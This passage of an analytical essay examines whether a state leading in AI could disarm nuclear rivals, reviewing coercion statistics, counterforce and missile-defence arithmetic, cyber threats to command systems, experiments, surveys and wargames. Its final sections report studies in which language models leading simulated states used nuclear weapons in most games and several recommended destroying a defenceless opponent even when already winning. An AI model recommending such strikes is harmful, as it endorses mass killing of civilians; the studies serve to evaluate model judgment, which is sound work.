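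They also distinguish threats that the target could foresee from surprises. A state that enters a crisis knowing its opponent is nuclear-armed has already taken the arsenal into account. Japan could not do this in 1945 because it did not know that the United States had atomic bombs. A dominant power that suddenly revealed a new weapon might therefore have more success than most of the record suggests. But Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its surrender is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed rival would respond.

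### Nuclear states against non-nuclear ones

A nuclear monopoly seems to help a state in a crisis more than a larger arsenal does. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, studied crises from 1945 to 2000, including 79 pairings in 36 crises in which at least one state had nuclear weapons. Nuclear states were more likely to prevail against a non-nuclear opponent than against another nuclear state, and their crises with non-nuclear states ended sooner than crises between two non-nuclear states.

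This appears to conflict with Sechser and Fuhrmann, but a state can prevail in a crisis by defending the status quo, whereas a compellent threat succeeds only if the target changes its behaviour. Beardsley and Asal also count any crisis that involves a nuclear state, even if nuclear weapons played no part. Downes and Glaser think the weapons played no part in the vast majority of these crises. The study's main weakness is again that nuclear states tend to have other advantages.

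Nuclear weapons may also bring influence without a crisis. In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, Gartzke and Jo (2009) tried to account for the greater likelihood that states already involved in conflicts will build the bomb. They found that nuclear weapons increased a state's diplomatic influence but had little effect on whether it fought. One of their measures of influence was how many other countries gave the state diplomatic recognition, for which the estimated effect was 0.168 (standard error 0.033). Fox and colleagues reproduced this number exactly in 2020 from the original data and code, but did not test whether it held under other assumptions. Recognition is a weak measure of power, since a country can exchange ambassadors with a nuclear state and still refuse its demands.

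Non-nuclear states have often defied nuclear ones. Paul Avey's 2019 book *Tempting Fate* examines why, mostly through case studies: Iraq and the United States, Egypt and Israel, China and the United States in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union and the United States in the late 1940s. He argues that weaker states keep their challenges limited so that the drawbacks of nuclear retaliation would outweigh its benefits. In 1973, for example, Egypt attacked Israeli forces in occupied Sinai without trying to destroy Israel. Weaker states may also seek outside support or rely on the general revulsion against using nuclear weapons.

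Avey finds, surprisingly, that states with weak conventional forces are better placed to resist a nuclear-armed state than strong ones, because they can't threaten its survival. So a dominant power's nuclear superiority would not stop weaker countries from resisting it, even those without nuclear weapons. But resisting would not make them safe. The United States could respond to Iraq's defiance with a conventional invasion, and the restraint that kept the conflict from going nuclear did not save Saddam Hussein's government.

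### Whether nuclear weapons prevent attack

The evidence on deterrence is somewhat better than the evidence on coercion. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) used the same period and crisis data to study how violently states acted towards nuclear-armed opponents. After allowing for two possible selection effects, they found that states showed restraint in turning to violence against these opponents, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States still developing the weapons had more crises than others. A rival that already has an arsenal may therefore be safer than one still trying to build it.

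Evidence about outright war is much thinner. Earlier research that compared pairs of states year by year implied that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In a 2015 article, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined this research with more suitable methods and found no significant difference between pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons and other pairs in the likelihood of war or lesser conflict.

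This doesn't show that nuclear deterrence fails. Wars are rare even without it, so the data are too sparse to distinguish a strong deterrent from a useless one. Suppose an ordinary pair of rivals has a 0.1 per cent chance of war each year, and the data cover a total of 300 years of relations between nuclear-armed pairs. Even if nuclear weapons made no difference, there would be about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no wars.

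Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. They attributed this to nuclear states expanding their interests after getting the bomb. That expansion might explain why nuclear states do not have fewer crises, since they could be making more demands while their opponents yield more often.

Conflict between two nuclear-armed states may also depend on how secure their arsenals are. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, models two states that can begin a conventional war and must then decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. He finds far more disputes between nuclear states when the nuclear balance is stable. This fits Beckley's point that solid deterrence can make limited conventional wars feel safer. A stable balance would also make it easier for a leading state to keep pressing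 its rivals abroad. The challenger in *Threading the Needle* needs a strong nuclear retaliatory capability as well as a suitable conventional option.

The statistical evidence modestly supports the view that a nuclear arsenal helps a state hold off a stronger one. Support for the view that a larger arsenal helps the stronger state coerce its rival is weaker and more disputed. Neither view has been tested directly, because neither the data nor the historical cases include a serious attempt by a dominant state to conquer or disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

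Some of the studies, including Beardsley and Asal's, classify states only by whether they have nuclear weapons. The data mostly come from decades when the major arsenals were becoming more secure. If a dominant power's technology made a rival's weapons useless, the rival would become more like the non-nuclear states in Beardsley and Asal's data, which lost more often and more quickly to nuclear-armed opponents.

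## Calculations of whether an arsenal can be destroyed or blocked

A leading state that wanted to escape a rival's second strike would probably have to combine all three methods Lalwani described: destroying the weapons, cutting the command links and intercepting whatever the rival launched. Each is likely to miss something. Hardly anyone disputes this simple arithmetic, but analysts disagree about whether a state far ahead in AI could do all three well enough, and soon enough, to catch its rivals unprepared.

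### How close to perfect a strike must be

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of them. On average, three survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.965 per cent against each warhead, or roughly one failure in 2,850.

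Missile defence reduces the number of warheads the strike must destroy. If ten warheads survive and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, the chance that none lands is about 35 per cent. A better defence would allow the leader a much less thorough strike. The table shows what the strike would have to achieve for a 90 per cent chance that none of the 300 warheads lands.

| Chance that the defence stops each surviving warhead | Success rate the strike needs against each warhead | Average number left to intercept |
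|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.965% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 99.65% | 1 |
| 99% | 96.5% | 11 |

These figures assume that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently, but warheads carried together share the same fate. Suppose the rival keeps all 300 on ten submarines, with 30 on each, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. Three warheads still survive on average, but the chance of destroying every warhead rises from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. In the other 10 per cent of cases, at least one submarine escapes with its 30 warheads. The average number of survivors is therefore a poor guide to the leader's chance of escaping retaliation.

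Some failures would ruin the whole attack, such as a spy warning the rival or the same decoy fooling every sensor. If the chance of such a failure is 5 per cent, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 95 per cent, however many weapons the leader adds. In the earlier example of when a disarming strike would be worthwhile, the prize needed to justify an attack differed by a factor of three between a 95 and a 99 per cent chance of success.

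### Lieber and Press's calculations

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) modelled an American nuclear attack on Russia and concluded that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm any other country by striking first. American weapons had improved, Russia's forces had decayed and China had modernised very slowly. Mother Jones (2006) reported that the modelled attack destroyed the entire Russian arsenal even if American weapons performed much worse than expected.

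In Lieber and Press's model, the United States used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, or between three and four for each. They debated the model with three critics in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). One critic, James Wirtz, argued that the assumptions decided the result. The model assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were on a few runways and its mobile missiles were in their garrisons. It also assumed that Russia launched nothing before the first warheads arrived, and that the United States prepared its whole force without anyone noticing. Wirtz pointed out that if Russia had the same advantages, the model would show Russian primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving. Lieber and Press had written that an attack on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail.

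Wirtz also doubted that opportunity and motive would ever coincide. In calm times a government has little reason to gamble on a nuclear attack. In a crisis it may have a reason, but by then both sides will probably have put their forces on alert, and a few missile trucks leaving their garrisons or a few submarines putting to sea could ruin the plan. This objection is good for an ordinary great power but weaker for a leader set on becoming a singleton, which would have a motive to attack in calm times too.

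His point about third countries is harder for such a leader to answer. Using most of the American arsenal on Russia might leave the United States with fewer usable weapons than Britain, France, China or even Israel. A leader that wants no rivals at all would need enough weapons left to deter or disarm everyone else.

Another critic, Tom Sauer, predicted that neither Russia nor China would respond much to American primacy. He thought they did not fear an attack and needed only a minimal deterrent, since one accurate and invulnerable weapon would be enough. Lieber and Press replied that President Putin had already promised to raise defence spending in response. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that Russian commentators had widely condemned Lieber and Press's thesis as illogical, badly supported and irresponsible. China's later behaviour also counts against Sauer's prediction. He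 put its arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, about 30 of them intercontinental, and it has since grown several times over.

Lieber and Press's later work relied less on Russian weakness and more on technology. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of a 2017 article, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If warheads fail independently, ten aimed at one silo would have had about a 61 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985, while three would have had a 99.9 per cent chance in 2017. Three warheads per silo would then have had an 82 per cent chance of destroying every silo in a force of 200.

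So a silo alone no longer gives a missile much protection. The rival can still launch the missile before the attack arrives, but its government would have only minutes to decide and might start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

Lieber and Press were more cautious about mobile weapons, which they considered easier to find than before but still a major challenge. American-led forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and sensors have improved greatly since then. They concluded that strong countries should be able to keep their forces safe, while weaker ones with small arsenals would struggle. In an earlier reply to critics, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016), they accepted that many countries could make their forces much more survivable "given enough time and motivation". This matters for a would-be singleton because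 a rival that feared for its independence would have plenty of motivation, though it might not have enough time.

### China's uncertain retaliation

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020), a Chinese specialist on nuclear strategy, similarly modelled China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that it was far from assured. Chinese leaders seem to have accepted this. In the summary of an earlier talk, Wu (2019) explained that they relied partly on the taboo against using nuclear weapons and cared more about keeping political control of their weapons than about making sure the weapons would survive.

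If Wu is right, a rival can deter a dominant power with a much less secure arsenal than American theorists thought necessary. The dominant power has to worry about missing some weapons, even if it would probably destroy them all. But nobody was trying to conquer China in those years, so its experience does not show that an uncertain deterrent would stop a dominant power with much more to gain.

Wu also judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical strength. That forecast predates recent progress in AI, but China's arsenal has also grown considerably since Wu made it.

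### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy noted that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. However, the leader would need an enormous number of drones, some in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also broadcast recordings of its submarines to create false targets, or keep the real ones close to home, protected by its own sensors. Winter-Levy cited a recent study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least twenty years.

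The Cold War record partly supports both sides of this debate. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press say the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was surprisingly good at this between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States could never have disarmed the Soviet Union, partly because it would also have had to destroy the land-based missiles and bombers at the same moment.

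AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, since picking out a truck in vast numbers of satellite images is the kind of task machine learning does well. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker must search by orders of magnitude. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the 2026 article discussed in earlier sections, ranks this as the part of a disarming strike most likely to succeed technically. Pimpale adds that Russia and China keep these launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker striking by surprise would not have to look for them.

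At first, a rival can respond cheaply by building decoys, driving its launchers faster or covering remote roads with netting. Pimpale estimates that the netting would take only weeks or months. He expects the leader to answer with new sensors. The rival would then need sealed tunnels or electric launchers, which would cost far more and remove much of the mobility that made the launchers attractive.

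### Command systems and cyberattack

A leader might try to stop the order to fire a rival's weapons instead of finding every weapon. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications stations. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Cutting off the government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response if its leaders were dead.

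The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that technology has made command systems especially vulnerable. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, and the hardest to assess. It might delay retaliation long enough for the dominant power to destroy its rival's weapons. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon stresses that any disruption would be temporary, so the dominant power would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government that controlled them.

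Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack outright into the systems that let a state launch on warning of an attack. But Anthropic's AI model Mythos has shown that AI can find flaws in software, and he argues that an attacker could use such flaws to confuse or delay the state's response, or to make its leaders less confident that an attack was real.

Success at finding flaws in ordinary software is weak evidence that an attacker could disable a nuclear command system. People monitor these systems, and the most sensitive parts may not be connected to any outside system. An attacker that was detected might set off the retaliation it was trying to prevent. The attacker also could not practise on the real system, so it would have to build a copy from whatever its spies had learned.

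Fearon suggests that a threatened state could isolate its command systems more rigorously and use printed tables of random codes. He admits he has no good answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems, but he thinks a world where AI could do that would have worse problems than nuclear vulnerability.

### Missile defence and the responses to it

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its whole territory, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but eleven warheads would use up the entire supply. One surviving submarine could carry many more than that. Decoys would make the shortage worse by drawing interceptors that cost much more than they do.

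President Trump wants to replace this limited system with Golden Dome, a national shield that would include interceptors in space. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready before he left office. Winter-Levy mentioned a figure of about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 600. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has built more than 300 new missile silos, and in 2021 it tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit and can approach from unexpected directions.

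CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) finds that most Chinese strategists do not think China needs as many weapons as the United States, provided that each side remains vulnerable to the other. Many once thought that China could preserve this balance with a small arsenal. But they also argue that the weaker side must upgrade its forces if the stronger side threatens its ability to retaliate. China's recent build-up fits this argument well, although China may also want more influence in a crisis over Taiwan.

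Russia has worked on weapons that avoid missile defences. In October 2025 President Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon attributes such work partly to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Pimpale is unimpressed by Poseidon because it can attack only coasts, and a dominant power able to find submarines could probably find it too.

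Even a perfect missile defense would not stop every nuclear weapon. Fearon and Winter-Levy both suggest that a desperate rival might smuggle small weapons into the leader's territory in advance. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have never managed to stop. Smuggling weapons would be extremely dangerous for the rival, because discovery could bring on the attack it feared. But the leader would have to search its own cities as well as the rival's forests and oceans, and could never be sure it had found every weapon.

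### Whether a leader could trust the answer

Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a disarming strike against a country that has protected its forces well. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. A state can test each type of missile and sensor separately, and AI might help it build much better simulations, but the state would still have no reliable way to check whether the simulations were right.

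To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,850 attempts, a state would need about 8,500 successful trials in a row. It might manage that with a cheap interceptor, but it could never do so with a coordinated attack on another country's entire arsenal.

Fearon also argues that intelligence cannot supply some information. If a general privately tosses a coin to decide where to send a launcher, no AI can predict the result before the order goes out. Edward Geist of RAND goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that sensor fusion, which combines readings from many different sensors into one reliable picture, may be impossible for any computer at the scale a disarming strike requires. Winter-Levy thinks the problem is very hard but is not sure he would go as far as Geist. The rival could also use AI to improve its decoys.

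Geist's claim is difficult to apply because it depends on how a particular search works. A problem that is impossible to solve in general can still be manageable if there are only a dozen submarines and the attacker knows roughly where they are. Fearon's argument about testing is more persuasive because it requires only that the leader could not know beforehand whether the strike would succeed. As Lalwani put it, a president told that an AI system had located all of China's weapons with complete certainty would still have to decide whether to believe it.

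Doubt about whether an arsenal can be destroyed or blocked deters a leader who values their cities and has a tolerable alternative to attacking. It would deter less in a crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike. A leader might then fire at an arsenal they did not expect to destroy completely, to reduce the damage from a war they thought was coming. Fearon thinks war is more likely to start from this kind of fear than from a planned attack.

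His conclusion also depends on how well the rival has protected its weapons. Russia and China can launch theirs from silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. North Korea has far fewer warheads and fewer ways to hide them. A leader might therefore be able to disarm its weakest rivals long before its strongest, but it would not become a singleton until it had dealt with them all.

### Pimpale's case for a breakout

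Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. In his shorter article, he explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses a spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage.

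He imagines a contest in the mid-2030s between the United States and China, in which AI has automated most engineering, software and paperwork. The country ahead in AI would use it to produce satellites, drones and interceptors cheaply and in huge numbers. The price of a ground-based interceptor might fall from about $70 million to $3 million, and 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. He expects this shield to fail against an intact arsenal but to cope with the few dozen missiles that might survive a good first strike. Breakout, the move from a sufficient AI lead to the ability to disarm the rival, would take an estimated two to five years.

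The cost estimates look optimistic. Pimpale supports them with the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on overheads, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on production and launches. If AI eliminated research and overhead costs but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would require much cheaper production too. Pimpale thinks that is possible, because production also involves a lot of office work and because parts get cheaper in large quantities. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

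AI progress may not be the main constraint. Pimpale expects AI systems to be able to complete tasks lasting several days on their own by the early 2030s. Even if this happens sooner, factories and rocket launches would not speed up as much, and he acknowledges that mass production relies on practical knowledge that AI may struggle to automate.

The scenario also needs both secrecy and a visible missile shield. Pimpale thinks an attack would be easiest without warning in peacetime, while the rival's mobile missiles were still in their garrisons. But he says missile defence makes the plan viable, and he expects it to take three to five years to build, in full view of the rival's satellites. A government that saw thousands of interceptors going into orbit would be unlikely to leave its launchers in their garrisons and its submarines in port. The low end of his breakout estimate is also shorter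 than the time he allows for building the shield.

Pimpale recognises this tension but thinks a rival that watched the build-up and saw it was going to lose might give in without a war. The leader would first have to convince the rival that the shield worked, even though nobody had tested it against a real attack.

### Build time and adaptation time

Winter-Levy identified the real disagreement between the two sides as how quickly the leader turns better AI into a military advantage compared with how quickly its rivals adapt. A rival becomes vulnerable if the leader can build that advantage in less time than the rival takes to notice and then respond.

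Suppose the leader takes four years to build a new sensor network. The rival notices after one year and needs two more to protect its launchers, so it is ready with a year to spare. If AI cuts the leader's build time to two years, the rival is exposed for a year. It would also be exposed for a year if the network took four years to build but the rival took three years to notice it. The invisible software improvements that Winter-Levy warned about are therefore more dangerous in this respect than a missile shield.

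Estimates of how long the rival needs to adapt vary widely because its options range from nets, which it can put up in weeks, to a new class of submarine, which may take more than a decade. The rival only has to keep the leader unsure of destroying enough of its arsenal, which it can do without matching the leader's technology or saving every weapon. The leader has to succeed against silos, launchers, submarines and anything the rival has recently invented, on the same day. These are strong reasons to expect a rival with money and competent engineers to stay ahead early in the competition.

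Arms races have often ended because both sides found them too expensive, but a leader with much cheaper production would have less reason to stop. Each new silo or decoy might cost the rival more to build than it cost the leader to overcome, and the gap could widen every year. Pimpale therefore expects that building more weapons would protect a lagging state at first but later stop being worthwhile. This argument applies more strongly to Russia, which has little AI industry, than to China, which could respond with its own AI and its very large manufacturing base.

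Institutions would also slow the leader down. Winter-Levy doubts that armed forces could adopt a new technology as fast as a laboratory could produce it, particularly when a mistake might destroy the country. They would have to train people, change their plans and persuade politicians. The rival would face the same delays, but putting more submarines to sea is a familiar precaution, while no military has ever launched a disarming strike.

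The evidence therefore favours Fearon and Winter-Levy's view for a lead that grows gradually, and for rivals as capable as China. Pimpale's breakout becomes plausible if AI transforms manufacturing as well as design and the rival is slow or poor. No published calculation can show which scenario is more likely, because build time and adaptation time depend on technology that does not yet exist.

Belief in a coming breakout could be dangerous even if the breakout never happened. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might loosen its launch procedures, attack the leader's satellites, or enlarge its arsenal while the leader was still years from being able to win a war.

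### Weapons of last resort

A rival that lost this race might turn to weapons that do not need to reach the leader's territory accurately, or at all. Pimpale discusses nuclear devices that a state would detonate on its own soil to spread fallout abroad, and also mentions biological weapons. He thinks the fallout might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the leading country, depending on how well it had prepared. That could be enough to deter the leader.

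Such weapons have serious drawbacks as a deterrent. Most fallout would land near the explosion, so the rival would suffer far more than a leader on the other side of an ocean. A biological weapon could escape from the laboratory that made it. Other countries would be at risk without gaining anything, so they would have good reason to impose sanctions. The rival would have to announce the weapon for it to deter anyone, which would give the leader a chance to prepare. Since using the weapon would kill so many of the rival's own citizens, the leader might doubt that the rival would carry out the threat unless the rival itself faced destruction.

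## Experiments, surveys and simulated crises

Whether a leader would risk a disarming strike or a threatened rival would attack first depends on human judgment as well as on missiles and sensors. Researchers have studied such decisions by placing students, members of the public and AI models in invented conflicts. Unlike historians, they can change one condition at a time, but their subjects have at most a few dollars at stake.

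### Attacks on a player who is growing stronger

According to the theory of the commitment problem, a declining state may fight now because nothing binds a rising state to its promises. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this with pairs of students who divided money. In each period, the rising player proposed a division and the declining player accepted or rejected it. If the declining player rejected it, there was a war: each player paid a fifth of one period's money, and a computer drew a winner, who took everything from then on. The rising player had a 30 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period and 70 per cent in every later one.

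Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue after each period. When that chance was 70 per cent, no first offer could make up for the declining player's later weakness, so in theory that player should always attack at once. When it was 30 per cent, the game would probably end after the first period, so the declining player should accept an offer of about 73 per cent of the money.

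Thirty-six students played each version, and each student faced the same 11 opponents twice. On the first pass, there were first-period attacks in 54 per cent of pairings in one version and 55 per cent in the other. On the second pass, declining players attacked in 63 per cent of pairings when the game was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it was not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 70 per cent of the money, which declining players rejected 61 per cent of the time when the game was likely to continue and 35 per cent when it was not.

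The theory therefore correctly predicted more attacks in the longer game, but its predicted rates were badly wrong, since it expected attacks in every pairing of the longer game and none in the shorter one. Low offers explain some of the extra fighting. In the shorter game, rising players offered only 63 per cent on average even on the second pass, and declining players in both versions almost always rejected offers of less than half. It is unclear whether they had worked out that these offers were too small or simply resented them.

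The students also seem to have needed practice before they chose with the future in mind. A government would probably decide only once whether to launch a preventive war against a particular rival, so the students' first choices may be a better guide than their later ones. But governments have advisers and more than a few minutes to think.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reports another set of laboratory experiments, in which the commitment problem sharply increased conflict but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. In Powell's brinkmanship model, private information about resolve causes crises. The two results are compatible if private information matters less once a shift in power has given one side a reason to fight.

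Neither result says much about wars that would ruin both sides. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, came closer by varying the cost of fighting. Their game has two stages, each with a prize worth 1. The rising player makes an offer in each stage, and a war in either stage decides who gets both prizes. If P is the declining player's chance of winning a war in the first stage and C is the cost of fighting, then fighting at once is worth

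2P − C.

Peace is worth at most 1 to the declining player, because the rising player can offer the whole first prize but has no reason to offer anything once it is stronger. Suppose P is 0.8. If C is 0.3, fighting is worth 1.3 and the declining player should attack. If C is 0.7, fighting is worth 0.9 and a large enough offer can prevent a war. If C were above 1, even a player certain of victory would do better to accept the whole first prize than to fight.

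Abbink and his colleagues found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller. Letting the rising player commit to its second offer in advance also reduced fighting, though by much less than the theory predicted. Players also fought less when they could talk freely before each round or played repeatedly with the same partner. High fighting costs almost eliminated preventive war, but only if the rising player's first offer was large enough.

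This is the best laboratory support for the argument that a leader's own arsenal protects it while it pulls ahead. A nuclear war would hurt a rival far more than the largest loss in the experiment, which was less than half of the total prize. The condition about the first offer also suggests that a leader may not be safe if it relies on its arsenal alone and offers its rivals nothing.

### A player who is always ahead

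The same economists had earlier studied a leader's temptation to strike. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), two players earned money over 12 rounds by choosing between lotteries that paid 1.70 to 3.40 Australian dollars. In each round they could also buy a "rocket" for 1 dollar or pay 1.50 to strike. A successful strike wiped out the victim's lottery earnings, cut its future earnings by 90 per cent and left it unable to strike back. If the players had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both. If the attacker had fewer, it ruined only itself.

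Striking cost money and earned none, so players who cared only about money would never have bought a rocket. But people did strike, and far more often when one player started half a rocket ahead. Players could buy only one whole rocket per round, so those two could never be exactly equal, and whoever was ahead could always strike safely. Abbink and his colleagues attribute the aggression to fear and a wish for self-protection. If they are right, a leading power might try to disarm a rival it had no interest in ruling.

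In this version of the game, the weaker player has no deterrent, which represents a situation where the leader can already disarm its rival with certainty. The game shows how dangerous that situation might be for the rival, but it cannot show whether a few surviving weapons would have restrained the leader.

In another version of the experiment, players could not see how many rockets their opponent had. They struck much less often, although they did not buy significantly fewer rockets. Any player who attacked might be facing a stronger opponent. This agrees with Wu's argument that uncertainty about China's ability to retaliate was enough to deter stronger powers. Secrecy might therefore serve a weak rival better than openness, at least until the leader can count the rival's weapons with sensors.

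### Public support for nuclear strikes

Public opinion might restrain a dominant power that could win with few losses. American officials after 1945 doubted that voters would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, but survey experiments suggest that Americans object to nuclear weapons less than one might expect.

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness. In the study's scenario, the United States could attack a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

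In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment that gave Americans a choice like President Truman's in 1945. Respondents imagined a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue an invasion expected to kill 20,000 of its soldiers or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. A little over half preferred the nuclear strike.

Later surveys in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, varied which country used nuclear weapons. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and respondents were no less supportive of use by an ally than by their own government.

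None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so the surveys measure what people would accept if retaliation were not a concern. A dominant power would be in that position after escaping its rivals' deterrents. The surveys suggest that public disapproval would then do little to prevent a strike, particularly if the government could say that it would save its own soldiers.

But these respondents were judging a strike on terrorists or a way to end a war that had already begun. A leader who attacked a peaceful rival to rule it would need support for something much harder to justify. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that this research gives people fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context. They based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Answering a survey also differs from ordering a strike, because a president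 who did so would be responsible for the deaths. A dictator might not care what the public thought.

### Wargames with people

Wargame players, unlike survey respondents, have to respond to events and sometimes to an opponent. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to language models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it reveals little about how experts would treat a nuclear-armed rival. The differences between the models and the experts are still a reason not to treat a model's choices as a forecast of what officials would do.

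The policy exercises on AI rivalry that Abecassis described are more directly relevant to a would-be singleton. Players were ready to sabotage each other's projects, which fits the prediction that a rival would resist before the leader was secure. However, the exercises are better evidence of what players wanted to do than of what they could have achieved.

### Language models as nuclear-armed leaders

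Language models can play many more games than officials have time for. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional states through 21 nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. One state had 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 but much larger conventional forces, so neither was weaker overall. On every turn, each model announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities.

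At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and attacks only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

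Losing players were most dangerous when time was short. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost every game without a deadline against the other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. The only deliberate all-out nuclear attack came from Gemini, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive. Two more all-out attacks happened when the simulation's random accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices.

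The game's rules encouraged escalation, which weakens these results as evidence against deterrence. On each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. Several scenarios also included a warning that backing down would bring a cascade of defections or challenges. A model that followed its instructions had little reason to concede anything. An all-out attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so a state that launched alone could win, which a secure second-strike capability is supposed to prevent.

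Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation. Nine language models advised a state that had the only nuclear weapons in a contest over resources. After nine rounds, each model chose the state's move for the tenth and last. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times per model in each of four languages. These are the launch rates in English.

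| Model | State is losing | Sides are level | State is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the most relevant to a dominant power because the state was far ahead and would have won without a strike. Four of the nine models still always recommended destroying its defenceless opponent. Others recommended the strike much less often when it was unnecessary. Claude Opus did so in most runs when its state was losing, but never when its state was winning.

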